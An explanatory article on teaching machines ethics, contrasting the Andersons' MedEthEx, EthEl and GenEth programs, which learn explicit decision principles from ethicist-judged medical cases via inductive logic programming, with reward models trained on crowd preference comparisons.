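# Teaching Machines Ethics from Expert-Labeled Cases and from Crowd Preferences

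## What does it mean to teach a machine ethics from examples?

Machine ethics is the field that aims to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. It differs from computer ethics, which has mostly studied how people use machines. The field took shape in the mid-2000s. AAAI (2005), an association of artificial intelligence researchers, published papers from an early symposium on topics ranging from formal logics of obligation to utilitarian robots.

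A designer can write an ethical theory into a machine directly, or can give the machine examples of moral judgments and have it generalize from them. Researchers have used examples in two very different ways. Between about 2005 and 2018, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built programs that learned short, readable rules from a handful of cases that ethicists had judged. Chatbot developers instead use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, at first mostly paid contractors, make many thousands of choices between two outputs, and a neural network learns from these choices to give outputs a numerical score.

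### One refusal, two ways to learn from it

A competent adult patient refuses an antibiotic his doctor recommends because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication. The drug would probably prevent complications, though not severe ones, and he understands the consequences of refusing it. Should the doctor accept his decision or try again to change his mind? *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) gives this example and says that medical ethicists would accept the patient's decision.

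The situation and that verdict together form a case, which consists of two possible actions and a judgment of which one is ethically preferable. The Andersons rate each action on each duty from −2, a strong violation, to +2, a strong satisfaction. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for respecting the patient's autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Trying again scores −1, +1 and +1. A learning program receives only these six numbers and the verdict, with no other information about the man, his faith or his illness.

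*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the authors' program, MedEthEx, learned a decision principle from four such cases. A decision principle is an explicit rule for when one action is ethically preferable to another. The principle it learned is that a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The mild religious refusal was not among the four cases, but the rule gives the same answer as the ethicists.

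Now suppose the doctor types her question into a chatbot, which drafts two replies. One advises her to respect the decision and the other suggests a further conversation. A labeler (anyone whose judgments serve as training data) picks the better reply without scoring autonomy or harm. This choice is called a preference comparison. The labeler may have liked the moral advice, the kinder tone or the clearer wording, but the record doesn't show which of these mattered. Developers collect many such choices from many labelers, on all sorts of subjects, and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each output. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

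### Jeremy and the arithmetic of pleasure

The Andersons did not begin with cases. Their first program, Jeremy, which their project page, *Machine Ethics*, dates to 2004, applied a theory that already came with its own arithmetic. Under hedonistic act utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure when everyone affected counts equally. Jeremy's user lists the people whom an action affects and estimates how pleasant it will be for each of them, on five steps from 2 down to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program then computes

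net pleasure = Σ (amount × likelihood), summed over everyone affected,

and recommends the action with the highest total.

The refusal case shows a flaw in this method. Suppose the doctor thinks it somewhat likely that accepting the refusal will be somewhat unpleasant for the patient, because of the complications. Accepting it then scores −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. If she expects another conversation to leave him neither pleased nor displeased, trying again scores 0, and Jeremy recommends it. The patient's religious conviction affects the scores only through how he will feel, and his claim to decide about his own body does not affect them.

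Anderson and colleagues require four things of a theory of right action: consistency, completeness, practicality, and agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They accept that utilitarianism meets the first three but argue that it fails the fourth, because it can permit violations of individual rights whenever they produce a greater total good, for instance killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The scores from −2 to +2 in their later work still reflect an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people it touches, as in their earlier utilitarian program, Jeremy.

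### Ross's duties and the principle he did not supply

To replace the single sum, the Andersons turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross's notion of a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) ranks this notion as the most innovative element of his theory. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but who may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. Ross thinks this is because the duty to relieve distress is the more pressing of the two duties in those circumstances, whereas a utilitarian would point to the greater good that results. In his view the promise still has force, since the person who breaks it feels compunction and ought to make it up to the friend.

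Ross supports this with a numerical example. In it, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for another person, to whom one has promised nothing. If only the total mattered, the extra unit would be enough reason to break the promise. Ross expects his readers to agree that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

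His list, for which he claims neither completeness nor finality, has seven kinds of duty:

- fidelity (keeping promises)
- reparation (making up for one's own wrongs)
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence (doing good to others)
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence (not injuring others)

He considers the duty not to harm others (non-maleficence) more stringent than the duty to help them (beneficence). People do not generally think it is justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal to give alms.

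Duties can conflict. Anderson and Anderson give the example of someone who has promised to clean his elderly parents' gutters today when a friend, to whom he owes a favor, calls because his car has broken down. Fidelity is a reason to help the parents, gratitude is a reason to help the friend, and beneficence is a reason to help both. Ross leaves the choice to considered opinion. The Andersons object that a machine has no such opinion to consult, that people's intuitions differ or fail them, and that anyone can rationalize a selfish choice by claiming that the convenient duty matters more.

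Ross anticipated this objection. He replied that his utilitarian rivals are no better off, since they too rely on opinion when they must compare, say, an amount of knowledge with an amount of pleasure. He also explained why we should not expect to find the missing principle. In his view, the general duties are self-evident, much as mathematical axioms are, but the rightness of a particular act depends on its whole nature. We judge that rightness roughly as we judge the beauty of a poem, which we do not deduce from the poem's separate merits and defects.

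The Andersons' project therefore depends on Ross being wrong, at least within narrow domains. Anderson and colleagues count only 18 possible cases of the refusal dilemma, and anyone can write down 18 consistent verdicts as a rule of some kind. A short rule that is learned from a few of the cases and gives the right answer in the others is stronger evidence against Ross. Even then, he could reply that describing an act with six numbers leaves out most of its nature.

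### Four principles for medicine

The Andersons used four principles instead of Ross's seven duties: beneficence, nonmaleficence, justice and respect for autonomy. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set these out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). The first three are among Ross's duties. The fourth reflects a change in medicine from doctors deciding for patients to patients taking part in the decision. Like Ross, Beauchamp and Childress offered no procedure for resolving conflicts.

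The refusal dilemma involves every principle except justice, and it depends mostly on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues apply three tests. The patient must sufficiently understand his situation and what forgoing treatment will probably lead to. He must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money. He must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints: pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change over time. The man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds passes all three tests. A patient who refused the same drug out of momentary panic would fail the third, and the doctor would have a reason to talk to him again.

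Medicine was partly a practical choice, because four principles are easier to handle than seven, Susan Anderson knew the subject, and health workers usually have the information that the scores require. More important for the method, biomedical ethicists agree with one another more often than ethicists in other applied fields do, and a program can learn a principle from experts only as far as they agree.

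### Rawls's route from verdicts to principles

The procedure for getting from agreed verdicts to a principle comes from John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls first asks whose judgments to use, and his answer is more democratic than the one the Andersons adopt when they use his procedure. A competent moral judge needs only normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, a willingness to reconsider, and the ability to imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls does not define competence by the principles a person holds, because testing those principles against that person's verdicts would then be circular.

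He is much stricter about the judgments. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the outcome, must have looked carefully into the facts and must feel certain. The conflict must be real, not hypothetical. The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. Other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third the opposite way and the rest cannot say, none of these verdicts counts.

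Once the verdicts are collected, the task is to find principles that would lead a competent person to the same verdicts if they applied the principles deliberately, case by case. Rawls also allows people to revise their verdicts in light of the principles. When they compare a principle with one of their own verdicts, they sometimes come to feel that the verdict was mistaken and give it up. He later named this kind of procedure reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as "the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments".

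The Andersons adopted Rawls's outline. They find or construct dilemmas on which ethicists agree, have a program extract a principle, test it on further cases and refine it. To extract the principle, they use inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Rawls had remarked that "there are no mechanical methods of discovery" for ethical principles, and the Andersons use ILP to attempt one on a small scale. Their version is also narrower than his in other ways. The judges are ethicists, and the cases are constructed, with answers from a published discussion by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. When a new case contradicts the principle, the program changes the principle and has no means of questioning the verdict.

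RLHF departs from Rawls in a different way. An ordinary contract labeler could qualify as one of his competent judges, but a quick choice between two drafts would seldom meet his conditions for a considered judgment. Developers also usually keep comparisons on which labelers disagree instead of discarding them.

### Why the machine should have a principle

The Andersons stated their goal using the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents in Moor's *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's later, more popular article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives the examples of devices that warn pilots when they fly too near the ground and cash machines that check a customer's balance before they pay out. An explicit ethical agent has general principles and applies them to varied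 situations, including those in which the principles conflict. Moor places one more kind on either side of these two. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is an ethical impact agent, merely because its operation has ethical consequences. A normal adult human, with consciousness and free will, is a full ethical agent.

The Andersons wanted explicit agents because they wanted machines that could justify what they do. In their view, a machine that learned to give correct verdicts every time would still lack something essential if it had no principle to cite for them. People will question what such machines do, and a principle that seems reasonable to them is an answer they can examine. A principle also guides the machine in situations its designers did not foresee. The Andersons set aside consciousness and free will. They argued that these bear on whether anyone can hold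 a machine responsible, but that a machine can do the right thing and cite its principle without them.

Moor also gives weight to justification. Because people often disagree about ethics, he thinks asking a robot for its reasons is a more credible test of its competence than comparing its decisions with human ones. But he leaves open how the robot acquires its ethics, and mentions training a neural network as one possibility. The Andersons' requirement is harder for RLHF to meet, because a reward model returns only a number. A chatbot can write a justification for its advice, but that text may have nothing to do with how it produced the advice.

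Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) prefer implicit agents to explicit ones wherever implicit ones are adequate, because designers can evaluate an implicit agent's moral choices while building it and give assurances about them. Explicit agents become the only option when the setting is too complex or unpredictable for designers to do this. By this reasoning, the refusal dilemma hardly needs an explicit agent, since a designer could check all 18 answers beforehand.

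### Four things to compare

The Andersons' method and RLHF differ in who judges, what form the learned result takes, how much data is used and how wide the domain is. Early work in machine ethics shows that these choices can be made separately, so a method need not pair a few experts with a rule or a large crowd with a score. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die. It learned from few examples and gave plausible answers to new cases, but it produced no rule, and Guarini concluded that a machine would need principles to revise what it had learned. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed collecting moral opinion from the whole web, "imitating millions, not a few", because they believed that most people behave ethically without having studied ethics. The Andersons suspected that users would demand better-than-average conduct from a machine.

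How a machine learns from moral judgments does not determine who should have the authority to make them. For example, ethicists could make the preference comparisons used to train a reward model, and a crowd could vote on the cases from which ILP learns a rule.

The form of the result determines what a person can inspect afterwards. A doctor can read the refusal principle and disagree with it. If the result is a reward model, she can collect its scores for as many replies as she likes, but she can't read its parameters the way she reads a principle.

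The amounts of data are hard to compare just by counting examples. Four cases were enough for MedEthEx partly because people had already chosen the duties, set the scale and scored each action. A reward model starts from the text of the replies and must learn from the comparisons alone which features matter.

MedEthEx covers one dilemma with two possible actions, while a chatbot's users can ask it about anything. Anderson and Anderson favored some deliberate limits on a machine's domain, since they thought machines should probably not act at all in matters on which ethicists have reached no consensus, "even if it means that we cannot use them as some would like."

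## How did MedEthEx turn four medical cases into a principle?

MedEthEx deals only with the refusal dilemma, in which a doctor must either accept her patient's decision or try again to change his mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen present the program in *MedEthEx* (2006) as a prototype advisor for health workers and a first step toward machines that deal with patients themselves.

Anderson and colleagues had practical reasons for starting with an advisory program. Such a program can serve a small group of people in a limited set of circumstances, and its users can supply the facts it needs. It can also leave a question to them when ethicists have not agreed on an answer. Anderson and colleagues expected the public to accept an advisor more readily than a machine that acts by itself, because a person would still make the decision.

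### From a patient to six numbers

The program needs a score for each action on nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Anderson and colleagues gave every score a fixed meaning in this dilemma.

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The doctor accepts the decision and believes it is fully autonomous |
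| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | The doctor accepts the decision but believes it is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | – |
| −1 | This action will probably cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The doctor tries again to change the patient's mind |
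| −2 | This action will probably cause severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it significantly | – |

The autonomy column has two gaps because the dilemma always involves autonomy to some extent and the doctor never forces treatment on the patient.

On harm and benefit, the two actions always have opposite scores. If accepting the refusal scores −2 for nonmaleficence, trying again scores +2. The six numbers therefore record only three facts: how much preventable harm is at stake (none, some or severe), how much benefit is at stake (none, some or a great deal), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Combining these gives the 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2).

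The scoring also gives the doctor credit for preventing severe harm just for talking to the patient again, even though he may still refuse.

### Four patients

The authors trained MedEthEx on four of the 18 cases.

The first patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and an antibiotic would almost certainly cure it. He refuses it for the same religious reasons as the man described earlier, who did not risk severe complications. As in that case, the doctor should accept the patient's decision, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body.

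The second patient has a virus that must run its course. Medication could only relieve some of the symptoms, and he refuses it because he has heard false rumors that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous because it depends on false information. The doctor should still accept it, because the drug would help him so little.

The third patient has incurable cancer, and more chemotherapy would give him a few extra months, relatively free of pain. He refuses it because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. The doctor should try again to change his mind. If she accepts his refusal, he will die sooner, and he might later regret giving up the chance to live longer.

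The fourth patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him, his career and social life have suffered, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. He refuses simple, safe surgery. The doctor is convinced that depression explains his refusal and that surgery could transform his life, so she should try again.

The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column lists the duty differentials (Δ), which measure how much better the right action satisfies each duty than the other action does.

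| Patient | Right action | Scores for accepting | Scores for trying again | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2. Virus | Accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. Cancer | Try again | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4. Facial growth | Try again | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | (0, 4, −2) |

For the antibiotic patient, accepting is better for autonomy by 2 − (−1) = 3 points and worse for each of the other two duties by 4 points, so the differentials are 3, −4 and −4. A differential is positive when the right action satisfies the duty better and negative when the wrong action does.

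### How inductive logic programming works

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains inductive logic programming (ILP) with a toy problem about who is happy. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Of the four, only Alice is happy.

An ILP program receives the facts about jobs and hobbies as background knowledge, with Alice as the one positive example of a happy person and Bob, Claire and Dave as negative examples. It then searches for a rule that fits these examples. "Lego builders are happy" fails because it also covers Bob. "Estate agents who enjoy Lego are happy" fails because it leaves out Alice. "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy" covers only Alice, so the program can return it.

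Cropper and Dumančić call a rule complete if, together with the background knowledge, it logically implies every positive example, and consistent if it implies no negative example. The program looks for a rule that is both. Real data often contain errors, so most ILP systems look for a rule that implies as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. MedEthEx aims for a perfect fit and so treats every verdict as correct.

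In MedEthEx the rule concerns pairs of actions. The program learns a relation called supersedes(Action1, Action2), which holds when the first action is ethically preferable to the second. Each of the four patients supplies one positive example. The authors made the negative examples by swapping the two actions. If accepting is preferable to trying again with the antibiotic patient, then trying again is not preferable to accepting. A swap reverses the sign of every differential, so the four negative examples are:

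- antibiotic, swapped: (4, 4, −3)
- virus, swapped: (0, 2, −2)
- cancer, swapped: (−2, −2, 2)
- facial growth, swapped: (0, −4, 2)

The program thus works from eight examples, but these contain only four ethical judgments.

The decision principle MedEthEx learns consists of one or more clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound for each of the three differentials, and a pair of actions satisfies the clause if all three of its differentials meet their bounds. A bound of −4 restricts nothing, because no differential can fall below −4. A pair satisfies the principle if it satisfies at least one clause.

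MedEthEx starts with the most general hypothesis, that every action is preferable to every other. This covers all the positive examples but also all the negative ones. The program then raises bounds and adds clauses until it has excluded the negative examples. Cropper and Dumančić describe this as top-down search. Many sets of clauses would fit eight examples, so the program needs a way to choose among them, which machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias. MedEthEx tends to place bounds on as few duties as it can.

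Anderson and colleagues said they chose ILP because they did not know in advance how the duties relate to one another, and they thought that simply giving each duty a weight would not be expressive enough. Logical rules also let them check automatically that the principle was consistent across all the cases.

### Finding the bounds by hand

The examples are few enough that we can find the same clauses by hand. For each patient, we look for the lowest bounds that his case meets and that exclude all four negative examples.

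The antibiotic patient's differentials are (−4, −4, 3). The first two, for nonmaleficence and beneficence, are already as low as possible, so raising either of those bounds would exclude him. Only the autonomy bound can be raised, and it must be 3 because the highest autonomy differential among the negative examples is 2.

The virus patient's case has the values (0, −2, 2). The swapped cancer example, (−2, −2, 2), differs from it only in nonmaleficence, so the bound on nonmaleficence must be at least −1 to exclude that example. The swapped growth example, (0, −4, 2), differs from the virus case only in beneficence, so excluding it requires a beneficence bound of −3. Only a bound on autonomy can exclude the swapped virus and antibiotic examples, and −1 excludes both.

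The cancer patient's case has differentials of (2, 2, −2), and the swapped virus example has (0, 2, −2). They differ only in nonmaleficence, so the bound for that duty must be 1. An autonomy bound of −2 excludes the swapped antibiotic example. These two bounds also exclude the other swapped examples, so beneficence needs no bound.

The case of the patient with the facial growth has the values (0, 4, −2). This time only beneficence separates it from the swapped virus example, so the beneficence bound must be 3. An autonomy bound of −2 again excludes the swapped antibiotic example, and nonmaleficence needs no bound.

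The results match the four clauses that Anderson and colleagues published:

| Clause | Δ nonmaleficence | Δ beneficence | Δ autonomy | Meaning in the refusal dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | Accept a fully autonomous refusal |
| 2 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | Accept a refusal that leads to no preventable harm and costs the patient no more than a modest benefit |
| 3 | ≥ 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any preventable harm |
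| 4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cost the patient a great benefit |

Together, the clauses make up the principle stated earlier. Clauses 3 and 4 give the conditions for challenging a refusal, and the doctor should accept all other refusals.

Because the program learned from only four verdicts, the one on the virus patient had a large influence on the principle. Comparing him with the cancer patient made any preventable harm a sufficient reason to try again, while comparing him with the patient who has the facial growth meant that a benefit was sufficient only if it was great. If the ethicists had decided that the doctor should try again with the virus patient too, the same procedure would have produced a rule to challenge every refusal that was not fully autonomous and meant losing even a small benefit.

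### The principle on all 18 cases

To apply the principle, MedEthEx subtracts one action's scores from the other's and checks whether the differentials satisfy any clause. When the man refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and the likely complications are not severe, subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting his refusal gives (−2, −2, 3). This satisfies clause 1, so the doctor should accept. If he refuses the same drug out of momentary panic, subtracting the scores for accepting from those for trying again gives (2, 2, −2). This satisfies clause 3, so the doctor should try again.

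The next table does this for every possible case, with the clauses that each answer satisfies in brackets.

| Preventable harm | Possible benefit | Fully autonomous refusal | Refusal not fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept (1, 2) | Accept (2) |
| None | Some | Accept (1, 2) | Accept (2): virus patient |
| None | Great | Accept (1) | Try again (4): facial growth patient |
| Some | None | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
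| Some | Some | Accept (1) | Try again (3): cancer patient |
| Some | Great | Accept (1) | Try again (3, 4) |
| Severe | None | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Severe | Some | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Severe | Great | Accept (1): antibiotic patient | Try again (3, 4) |

The doctor should accept the refusal in 11 cases and try again in 7. Clause 1 covers all nine fully autonomous refusals. Clause 2 covers four cases, two of which clause 1 already covers. Clause 3 covers six of the seven cases in which the doctor should try again. Clause 4 covers three, but the only one it adds is the case of the patient with the facial growth, from which the program learned the clause. No case satisfies clauses favoring both actions, so the principle always recommends exactly one.

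Two of the 18 cases are possible only in theory. In the top row, the treatment would neither prevent harm nor do any good, so a doctor is very unlikely to have recommended it.

### How far the program generalized

Anderson and Anderson report that the principle gives the correct answer in all 14 cases not used in training. Twelve of these required very little generalization. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less at stake, which settles the other eight fully autonomous refusals. If she should accept the virus patient's misinformed refusal, she should accept a similar one with nothing at stake. If she should try again with the cancer patient, she should also try again when there is more harm or benefit at stake and nothing else has changed, which settles three more cases. Anderson and colleagues call this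 kind of step a commonsense inference. Ross doubted that anyone would find a general principle for weighing duties, and he could agree with all 12 answers and still doubt it.

In the remaining two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to some harm or severe harm, but the patient would lose no benefit. For example, a patient might believe a false rumor and refuse a precaution against a minor infection that would not otherwise improve his life. The training cases don't settle what the doctor should do. The cancer patient was the only one for whom harm counted in favor of the right answer, and he also stood to lose some benefit. The program left beneficence out of clause 3 because the clause could exclude all the negative examples without it.

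A different rule would fit the training cases equally well. It assigns one point for some harm or some benefit, and two points for severe harm or great benefit. The doctor challenges a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the points add up to at least two. The virus patient has one point, and the cancer patient and the patient with the facial growth have two each, so the rule gives the right answer for all three. Under this rule, the doctor also accepts the antibiotic patient's refusal, because it is fully autonomous. Across the whole grid, the rule agrees with MedEthEx in 17 of the 18 cases. They differ only when a refusal is not fully autonomous and some harm but no benefit is at stake. In that case, MedEthEx recommends trying again, while the points rule recommends accepting the refusal.

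This one case matters because the points rule treats harm and benefit as equally important. Anderson and colleagues argue that their principle supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is more stringent than the duty to help. The four training cases alone do not favor his view over the points rule, so the support has to come from the ethicists' verdict on the one case where the principle and the points rule disagree. Anderson and Anderson count the program's answer there as correct.

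Even with that verdict, the support is limited, because preventing harm and doing good never conflict in this dilemma. When a treatment would do both, both are reasons to try again. Suppose instead that a patient must choose between two treatments and is equally willing to have either. One would prevent severe harm, and the other would greatly improve his quality of life. The first is preferable under clause 3, with differentials of (4, −4, 0), and the second is preferable under clause 4, with (−4, 4, 0). The principle ranks each treatment above the other, so it does not settle whether preventing harm matters more than doing good.

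The authors allow for this kind of failure. They treat the space that the clauses cover as an assumption that holds until a counterexample turns up, when the program can adjust the bounds of that space. *GENETH*, a paper on a later program that also learns principles from cases, calls verdicts on untested cases "provisional determinations".

The 14 test cases were the combinations of scores left over once the authors had chosen the duties, the levels and the training cases. The correct answers came from the same published discussion and project ethicist as the training verdicts, so this was not an independent test, and it did not involve real patients. Within this small grid, four well-chosen verdicts and a simple learning procedure were enough to recover the experts' answers to the rest, and the authors believed that nobody had stated the resulting principle explicitly before. But the result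 does not show how well the principle would work in a hospital, where someone must first decide which of the 18 cases a patient fits.

### What the doctor still has to judge

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, distinguish top-down systems, which start from an ethical theory, from bottom-up systems, which learn. MedEthEx is partly both, because people chose its duties and it learned only how to weigh them. Cropper and Dumančić note that critics often object to ILP's heavy reliance on background knowledge that experts must prepare by hand. The scores play a similar role in MedEthEx.

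The scores leave out a great deal. The cancer patient will die some months sooner if the doctor accepts his refusal, while the man who panics about the antibiotic risks complications that are not severe. Both cases have the same six scores, so MedEthEx cannot treat them differently. If ethicists gave opposite verdicts on two such patients, no rule based on these scores could be both complete and consistent. Anderson and Anderson say that either the scale would then need more levels or the description must be missing an ethically relevant feature. In either case, people would have to notice the problem and revise the scores.

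Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to putting a number on autonomy. They think the approach works for a patient's refusal of treatment only because the patient is the only person who would benefit. In their counterexample, a company gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which pleases the media and raises the share price. If 10,000 stockholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy would have to count as −10,001 to outweigh their gains. With a single stockholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

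This would be a serious problem for a program like Jeremy, which added up its scores, but MedEthEx does not add them. If imprisoning the manager scores −2 for autonomy and leaving her free scores +2, the differential is 4, which satisfies clause 1 no matter how many stockholders there are.

Hooker and Kim's own account of autonomy raises a more difficult question for MedEthEx. They hold that we violate people's autonomy when we interfere with what they have decided to do and their reasons for deciding it. Suppose someone has decided to cross the street as soon as no cars are coming, and steps out without noticing a car. Pulling her back does not violate her autonomy, because she never planned to walk in front of a car. By the same reasoning, if the virus patient refused the drug only because he thought it unsafe, a doctor who tells him the rumors are false does not interfere with his decision.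 MedEthEx nevertheless gives trying again −1 for autonomy in every case, whether the doctor is correcting a mistake or pressing a patient who already understands everything.

Each new patient's case also needs scores. Doctors were not expected to produce these unaided, so MedEthEx was designed with an interface that asks the doctor questions about the case and turns the answers into numbers. For each duty, the interface follows a branching series of questions, which draws on what ethicists know about the dilemma, until it reaches a score or needs more information.

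The doctor's most important answer is usually whether the refusal is fully autonomous. In seven of the table's nine combinations of harm and benefit, this answer alone determines whether she should accept the refusal or try again. The doctor of the patient with the facial growth thinks depression explains his refusal, but a colleague might think he has considered the operation carefully and does not want it. If the colleague is right, accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy instead of +1, and MedEthEx recommends accepting it. The two doctors could therefore agree on the principle but reach opposite conclusions about the patient.

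## How was the method carried into eldercare and other domains?

MedEthEx advised a doctor, who then made the decision. The Andersons' next program, EthEl, used the same principle to choose a machine's actions. It decided when to remind an elderly patient to take a dose of medication and when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that the patient had not taken it.

### The refusal dilemma without the doctor

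The Andersons treated this as the refusal dilemma in a new setting. Notifying the overseer corresponds to trying again to change the patient's mind, and leaving the patient alone corresponds to accepting the refusal. The same three duties apply. A missed dose may harm the patient or deprive them of some benefit, while constant reminders or a hasty report to the overseer would not respect the patient's autonomy.

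Under MedEthEx's principle, a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal only if it is not fully autonomous. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' 2010 article in *Scientific American*, omits that condition from the robot's principle and says the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. *GENETH* explains that the robot's dilemma needs a narrower range of autonomy scores than the doctor's. Leaving the patient alone always scores +1 for autonomy, and notifying the overseer always scores −1.

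Under this version, the robot would report the man who refuses an antibiotic because of his faith, although a doctor should accept his decision. The change is smaller than it looks, because the overseer who receives the report can still accept the refusal, which in effect leaves the judgment about autonomy to a person. But the robot would still report a patient who has thought the matter through.

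### How the robot's scores change with time

A doctor using MedEthEx scores a case once. EthEl has to follow a situation that gets worse by the hour, so the overseer enters five facts about each medication:

- the time at which the patient should take it
- the most harm that could result from not taking it
- how long it would take for that harm to occur
- the most good that taking it could do
- how long it would take for the patient to lose that good

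From these facts the robot calculates how far each action currently satisfies or violates each duty. As time passes, reminding and notifying score higher on preventing harm and doing good, and doing nothing scores lower. The robot reminds the patient when the principle makes reminding preferable to not reminding. If the patient ignores the reminder, the robot uses the same test to decide whether to notify the overseer.

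The following timeline uses invented numbers. A tablet is due at noon. Missing it could cause severe harm (2 points) after eight hours and would lose the patient a small benefit (1 point) after four. Suppose that the harm and the lost benefit both build up at a steady rate, and that the patient refused a reminder at noon. Notifying becomes preferable when its differential reaches 1 for harm or 3 for benefit. Scores are listed in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

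| Time | Notify | Do not notify | Duty differentials for notifying | Preferable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | (0, 0, −2) | Do not notify |
| 1 p.m. | +0.25, +0.25, −1 | −0.25, −0.25, +1 | (0.5, 0.5, −2) | Do not notify |
| 2 p.m. | +0.5, +0.5, −1 | −0.5, −0.5, +1 | (1, 1, −2) | Changeover |
| 3 p.m. | +0.75, +0.75, −1 | −0.75, −0.75, +1 | (1.5, 1.5, −2) | Notify |

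At exactly 2 p.m. each action satisfies one of the clauses, and after that only notifying does. The small benefit doesn't affect this, since its differential can never exceed 2. If the tablet prevented no harm but offered a great benefit that the patient would lose over four hours, the robot would notify the overseer at 3 p.m., when the benefit differential would reach 3.

Gradual scores also make the exact changeover point matter, which it did not in MedEthEx. When scores are whole numbers and the two actions mirror each other, a harm differential can only be 0, 2 or 4 in size, so a changeover anywhere between 0 and 2 fits the ethicists' verdicts equally well. The program arrived at 1 because it raises its bounds one step at a time. In the timeline, a changeover at 2 would delay the message from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m., and the ethicists' verdicts are not enough to determine which is right.

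### The Nao demonstration

The Andersons put the principle into Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. According to Scientific American, the robot could find a patient who needed a reminder, walk over, bring the medication, talk with the patient and e-mail the overseer if necessary. The learning took place while the Andersons were designing the software, before they wrote the finished principle into the robot's program. The robot did not learn from the patients it served.

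A University of Connecticut news release, *The ethical robot (w/ Video)* (Buckley and Eckhardt, 2010), announced that programming a robot to behave ethically had "never been done before". The Andersons claimed more narrowly that, to their knowledge, Nao was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. The demonstration showed that a robot could run the principle with a few possible actions, but it did not test whether patients took their medication more reliably or felt that the robot respected them.

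### How GenEth builds its own list of duties

People fixed the duties and scales for MedEthEx and EthEl before any learning began. The Andersons' next program, GenEth, starts with no duties, only the general idea that actions have ethically relevant features, such as harm or benefit, and that a machine has a duty to maximize or minimize each one. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the program builds the features, duties and scales from the ethicist's answers.

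As a first test, the Andersons used GenEth to learn the medication principle again from nothing. *GENETH* follows the dialog case by case.

In the first case, the patient refuses a dose and will be harmed without it. The ethicist enters "notify" as the preferable action and lists harm as a feature of not notifying. Because the worse action involves harm, the program infers a duty to minimize harm. Once the ethicist confirms this duty, the program scores notifying +1 and not notifying −1.

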